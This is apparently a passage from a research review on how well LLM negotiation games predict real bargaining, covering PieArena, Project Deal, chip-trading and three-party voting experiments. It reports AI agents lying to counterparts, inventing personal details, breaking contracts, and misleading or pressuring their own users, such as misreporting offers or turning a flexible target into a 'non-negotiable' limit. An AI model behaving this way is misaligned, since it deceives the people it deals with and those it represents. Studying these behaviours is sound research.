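The pool game can include people, but most rankings come from agents playing other agents. In *PieArena*, business students negotiated with GPT-5 over the price of a property, with the student always as the seller. In a balanced set of 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain. The students did better in a job negotiation with seven issues, taking 53.8% of the gain over 40 deals, though that share is not reliably different from half.

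Judged on the price negotiation alone, GPT-5 would seem clearly the better bargainer. The result changed in the second, multi-issue exercise, but the number of issues may not be the reason. The students had received coaching in multi-issue negotiation just before that exercise, and they played both roles in it.

Another job negotiation measured how much of the maximum joint gain each pair achieved. Twenty-three pairs of students averaged 87.4%. GPT-5 achieved 96.0% with a copy of itself, while Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%, or 90.3% with extra prompts that helped it track the negotiation and plan. Agents can therefore match trained people at finding good trades if they are given the values beforehand.

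Agents and people can earn equal scores without being interchangeable. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 216 people played in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and the other colours had private values between $0.10 and $1.00. Every player proposed three trades, and people received their gains in cash. The researchers then repeated the games with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents.

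People and GPT-4o did about equally well in the version with three colours (59% and 62% of the possible gain), but they traded differently. People tended to offer about one chip for each chip they requested. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it requested, sometimes as many as five for one, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. The Bayesian agents requested more chips than they offered and earned the most, even though many of their offers were refused.

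Each group contained only one kind of player, so the results cannot show how GPT-4o would have done against people. An agent that offers five chips for one may score well among similar agents but badly against a person who notices the habit. The study suggests that people who realise they are facing such an agent may become more aggressive. Li and colleagues' cooperative agent had also done somewhat worse with people than with other agents. The evidence that how well an agent does depends on its opponents is therefore fairly strong, though few experiments have mixed people and current language models.

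Vaccaro and colleagues offer some evidence that results carry over from agents to people. By the time of their report, 259 people had negotiated 1,550 times with the competition's agents. The agents' and people's ratings of how the negotiation had felt had a correlation of 0.54, so one set of ratings accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the other. These ratings also don't measure how good the deals were.

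### Reputation and enforcement

Players in the pool game have no reason to care what their opponent thinks of them afterwards. *PieArena* suggests that this affects which agents do best. It rated negotiation transcripts for lies and for the reputation each agent would earn. The lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. The side that lied more tended to get a slightly larger share of the gain, while the side with the better reputation tended to get a smaller one. Agents' average reputation scores ranged from the mid-0.5s to about 0.65, and a gap of 0.1 between the two sides went with a difference of about 2.3 percentage points in the share.

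In repeated dealings, an agent might lose more from a poor reputation than it gained by lying. None of these experiments tested that, because each negotiation was independent of the others. The benefit of lying is also uncertain, since Pan and colleagues found no correlation between misconduct and payouts when they counted a wider range of false statements, including apparent misunderstandings.

Lying may be less of a problem in multi-issue games than in price-only negotiations. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4% with several issues and 46.8% with price alone. *PieArena* suggests that agents rely more on unverifiable claims about costs and rival offers when they negotiate only over price.

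People sometimes value their reputation more than money. One employee in Project Deal wanted his agent to seem "nice and not a haggler" because he would be trading with colleagues. If that agent sold his things for a few dollars less than it could have, it may have done what he wanted, but the sale would count as a failure if scored on price.

Enforcement matters too, at least in simulations. Sajja and colleagues' models often broke contracts that their partners were keeping, which cannot happen in the pool game. The employees in Project Deal did exchange their goods, but colleagues who meet every day have more reason to keep their word than strangers on the internet do.

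In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, already allows software agents to form contracts. Anthropic's claim that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong there. It is less clear who would settle a dispute in practice. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) forecasts that a few platforms will control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Scores in the pool game don't measure whether an agent's deals would survive such a dispute.

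### New issues and more parties

Good negotiators often break a deadlock by introducing a new term. Project Deal let agents trade more than belongings, and one offered a free day with its owner's dog. Another agent accepted after a long discussion, and the two employees went through with the deal. But the first agent had been offering the day with the dog all along, so the example doesn't show an agent inventing a new term to rescue a deal. The agents also made up personal details during the negotiations, and one claimed to be busy moving into a new home.

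Pan and colleagues counted proposing terms from outside the game as misconduct. Such proposals appeared in 0.7% of negotiations without a user and 1.1% with one, a difference that could be chance. In one example, an engineer's agent offers a lower hourly rate in return for guaranteed future work. The game does not allow this, but it might be an excellent proposal in a real negotiation. The low rates show that the models mostly kept to the rules, but they don't measure how well the models would invent useful terms if allowed to. Nobody has yet shown whether leaving this ability out of the test changes how agents rank.

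A game with three parties also needs a rule for how many of them must agree. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives, each for its own group. One asked for a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff. All the payoffs were public. The table shows one game in which an offer needed all three votes.

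| Plan | Proposer's group | Group that made the request | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The group that made the request would have lost 9 points under the offer, so its representative voted no and everyone got the fallback. The second compromise would have gained the proposer's group 16 points and left the other two groups better off as well. Someone who saw only the vote might blame the group that made the request for the failure, although it had asked for a plan that helped everyone.

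In 60 games of this kind with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, only 6 ended in a deal that benefited all three groups. The number rose to 31 when Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan and changed nothing else. In both conditions, the proposer had a reminder that the offer needed three votes. The failures came from the proposals, since voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group at risk rejected all 83 that would have harmed it.

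Even the higher figure is modest. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a random proposer would have offered one of them about half the time. Always offering the requested plan would have put a plan that helped everyone to the vote in all 60 games.

Ali compared voting rules in an earlier set of 12 games with GPT-4.1, each played with and without the messages. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left a group worse off than its fallback. When all three groups had to agree, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. The veto protected the weakest group mainly by preventing deals, because the proposers seldom offered the compromise.

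In these simulations, the number of parties and the voting rule mattered a great deal. A ranking from two-player games would miss such effects, because every deal there needs both players' consent. But one model played all three roles in each game, the representatives chose from a fixed list of plans, and each round ended with a single final offer. The proposers might do better or worse with hidden values or longer talks.

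In Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, an open simulation in which many agents buy and sell, leading models could reach good outcomes in ideal conditions but did worse as the market grew. Some agents could be manipulated, and the market showed a bias related to speed.

### A person who can step in

Nobody could intervene in Project Deal once the market had opened, and Anthropic says it does not recommend using agents this way. Pan and colleagues studied agents that involve the user, with another language model playing the user. These agents had to ask for the user's preferences and limits, could consult the user during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. In the runs without a user, the agent's prompt contained the preferences and limits.

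Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average across the seven games than agents without one. The gain vanished when the user gave only replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and fell to 7.0% when the user answered questions at the start and then left everything to the agent. The content of the conversation therefore mattered, and about half of the benefit came from the first consultation. This fits Project Swap's finding that agents often lack information about the people they represent, although the agents without a user in this study already had that information in their prompts.

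Only one side had a user in these comparisons. If both sides had a user while haggling over a price, their payouts would probably not both rise.

The user's presence also raised the share of negotiations in which an agent presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit, from 2.9% to 17.4%. In one case, the user had described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. In 14.3% of negotiations, agents misled or pressured their own user, for example by misreporting an offer. This rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The average was still 8.6% when the user gave only the stock reply.

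In "Deal or No Deal", adding a user barely changed payouts on average, but the effect on individual models ranged from −5.2% to 4.4%, which could still reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores. Leaving out the user matters more when choosing an agent to trust, because a game without a user cannot show whether an agent misleads the person it works for. No one has yet tested whether agents treat real people the same way.

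### How to test transfer directly

A game can predict performance in real deals even if it leaves out most of what happens in them. Its ranking of agents will carry over if the missing features affect all agents about equally or reward the same abilities as the game. There is some reason to expect this, because general skills such as keeping track of offers and avoiding arithmetic errors help both in dividing hats in a game and in bargaining over a used bicycle. But the ranking could change if an agent is excellent at dividing items whose values it is given and poor at finding out what its owner wants.

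The existing studies cannot show whether results from the games carry over to real deals, because they rank different agents in different settings. Project Deal compared only two models, so even if someone had first ranked them in the pool game, the two rankings would have had a 50% chance of agreeing by luck. Zhang and colleagues' rankings agreed closely across two versions of their price game, but the opponent in both was a script.

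A direct test would rank the same agents twice, once in the game and once in real deals. Researchers could create ten agents by running each of five models with two different prompts. The agents would first play the pool game with assigned values. The researchers would then randomly assign them to people who wanted to trade several belongings at once, without telling anyone which agent they had. The people would carry out the resulting deals.

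To score the real deals, researchers would need to know what the goods were worth to their new owners. They could ask each person to choose between the goods and various sums of money, then carry out one of those choices at random to give people a reason to answer honestly. With ten agents, the correlation between their rankings in the game and in real deals would have to be about 0.65 or higher to be unlikely to arise by chance. A lower correlation would not prove that the game's results don't carry over. If half of the variation in the agents' real-deal scores were luck, the correlation would be only about 0.7 even if the game and the real deals tested exactly the same ability.

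If agents ranked differently in the games and in real deals, an intermediate test would help to explain why. The agents could divide real items after learning from a short interview how much people value them. If the ranking changed at this stage, the cause would be how well agents learn people's preferences. If it changed only when people traded with one another over time, the more likely causes would be reputation, enforcement or new issues.

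Such a test would need many deals. Project Deal used 782 transactions across its four runs to detect a difference of $2.68 between a company's strongest and smallest models. Detecting a difference one third as large with the same reliability would take about nine times as many, or roughly 7,000. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that ranking their agents reliably against people requires at least 100 negotiations per agent, or 25,300 for all 253 agents. Their volunteers had completed 1,550, about six per agent. That total would be enough to rank ten agents, which would require 1,000.
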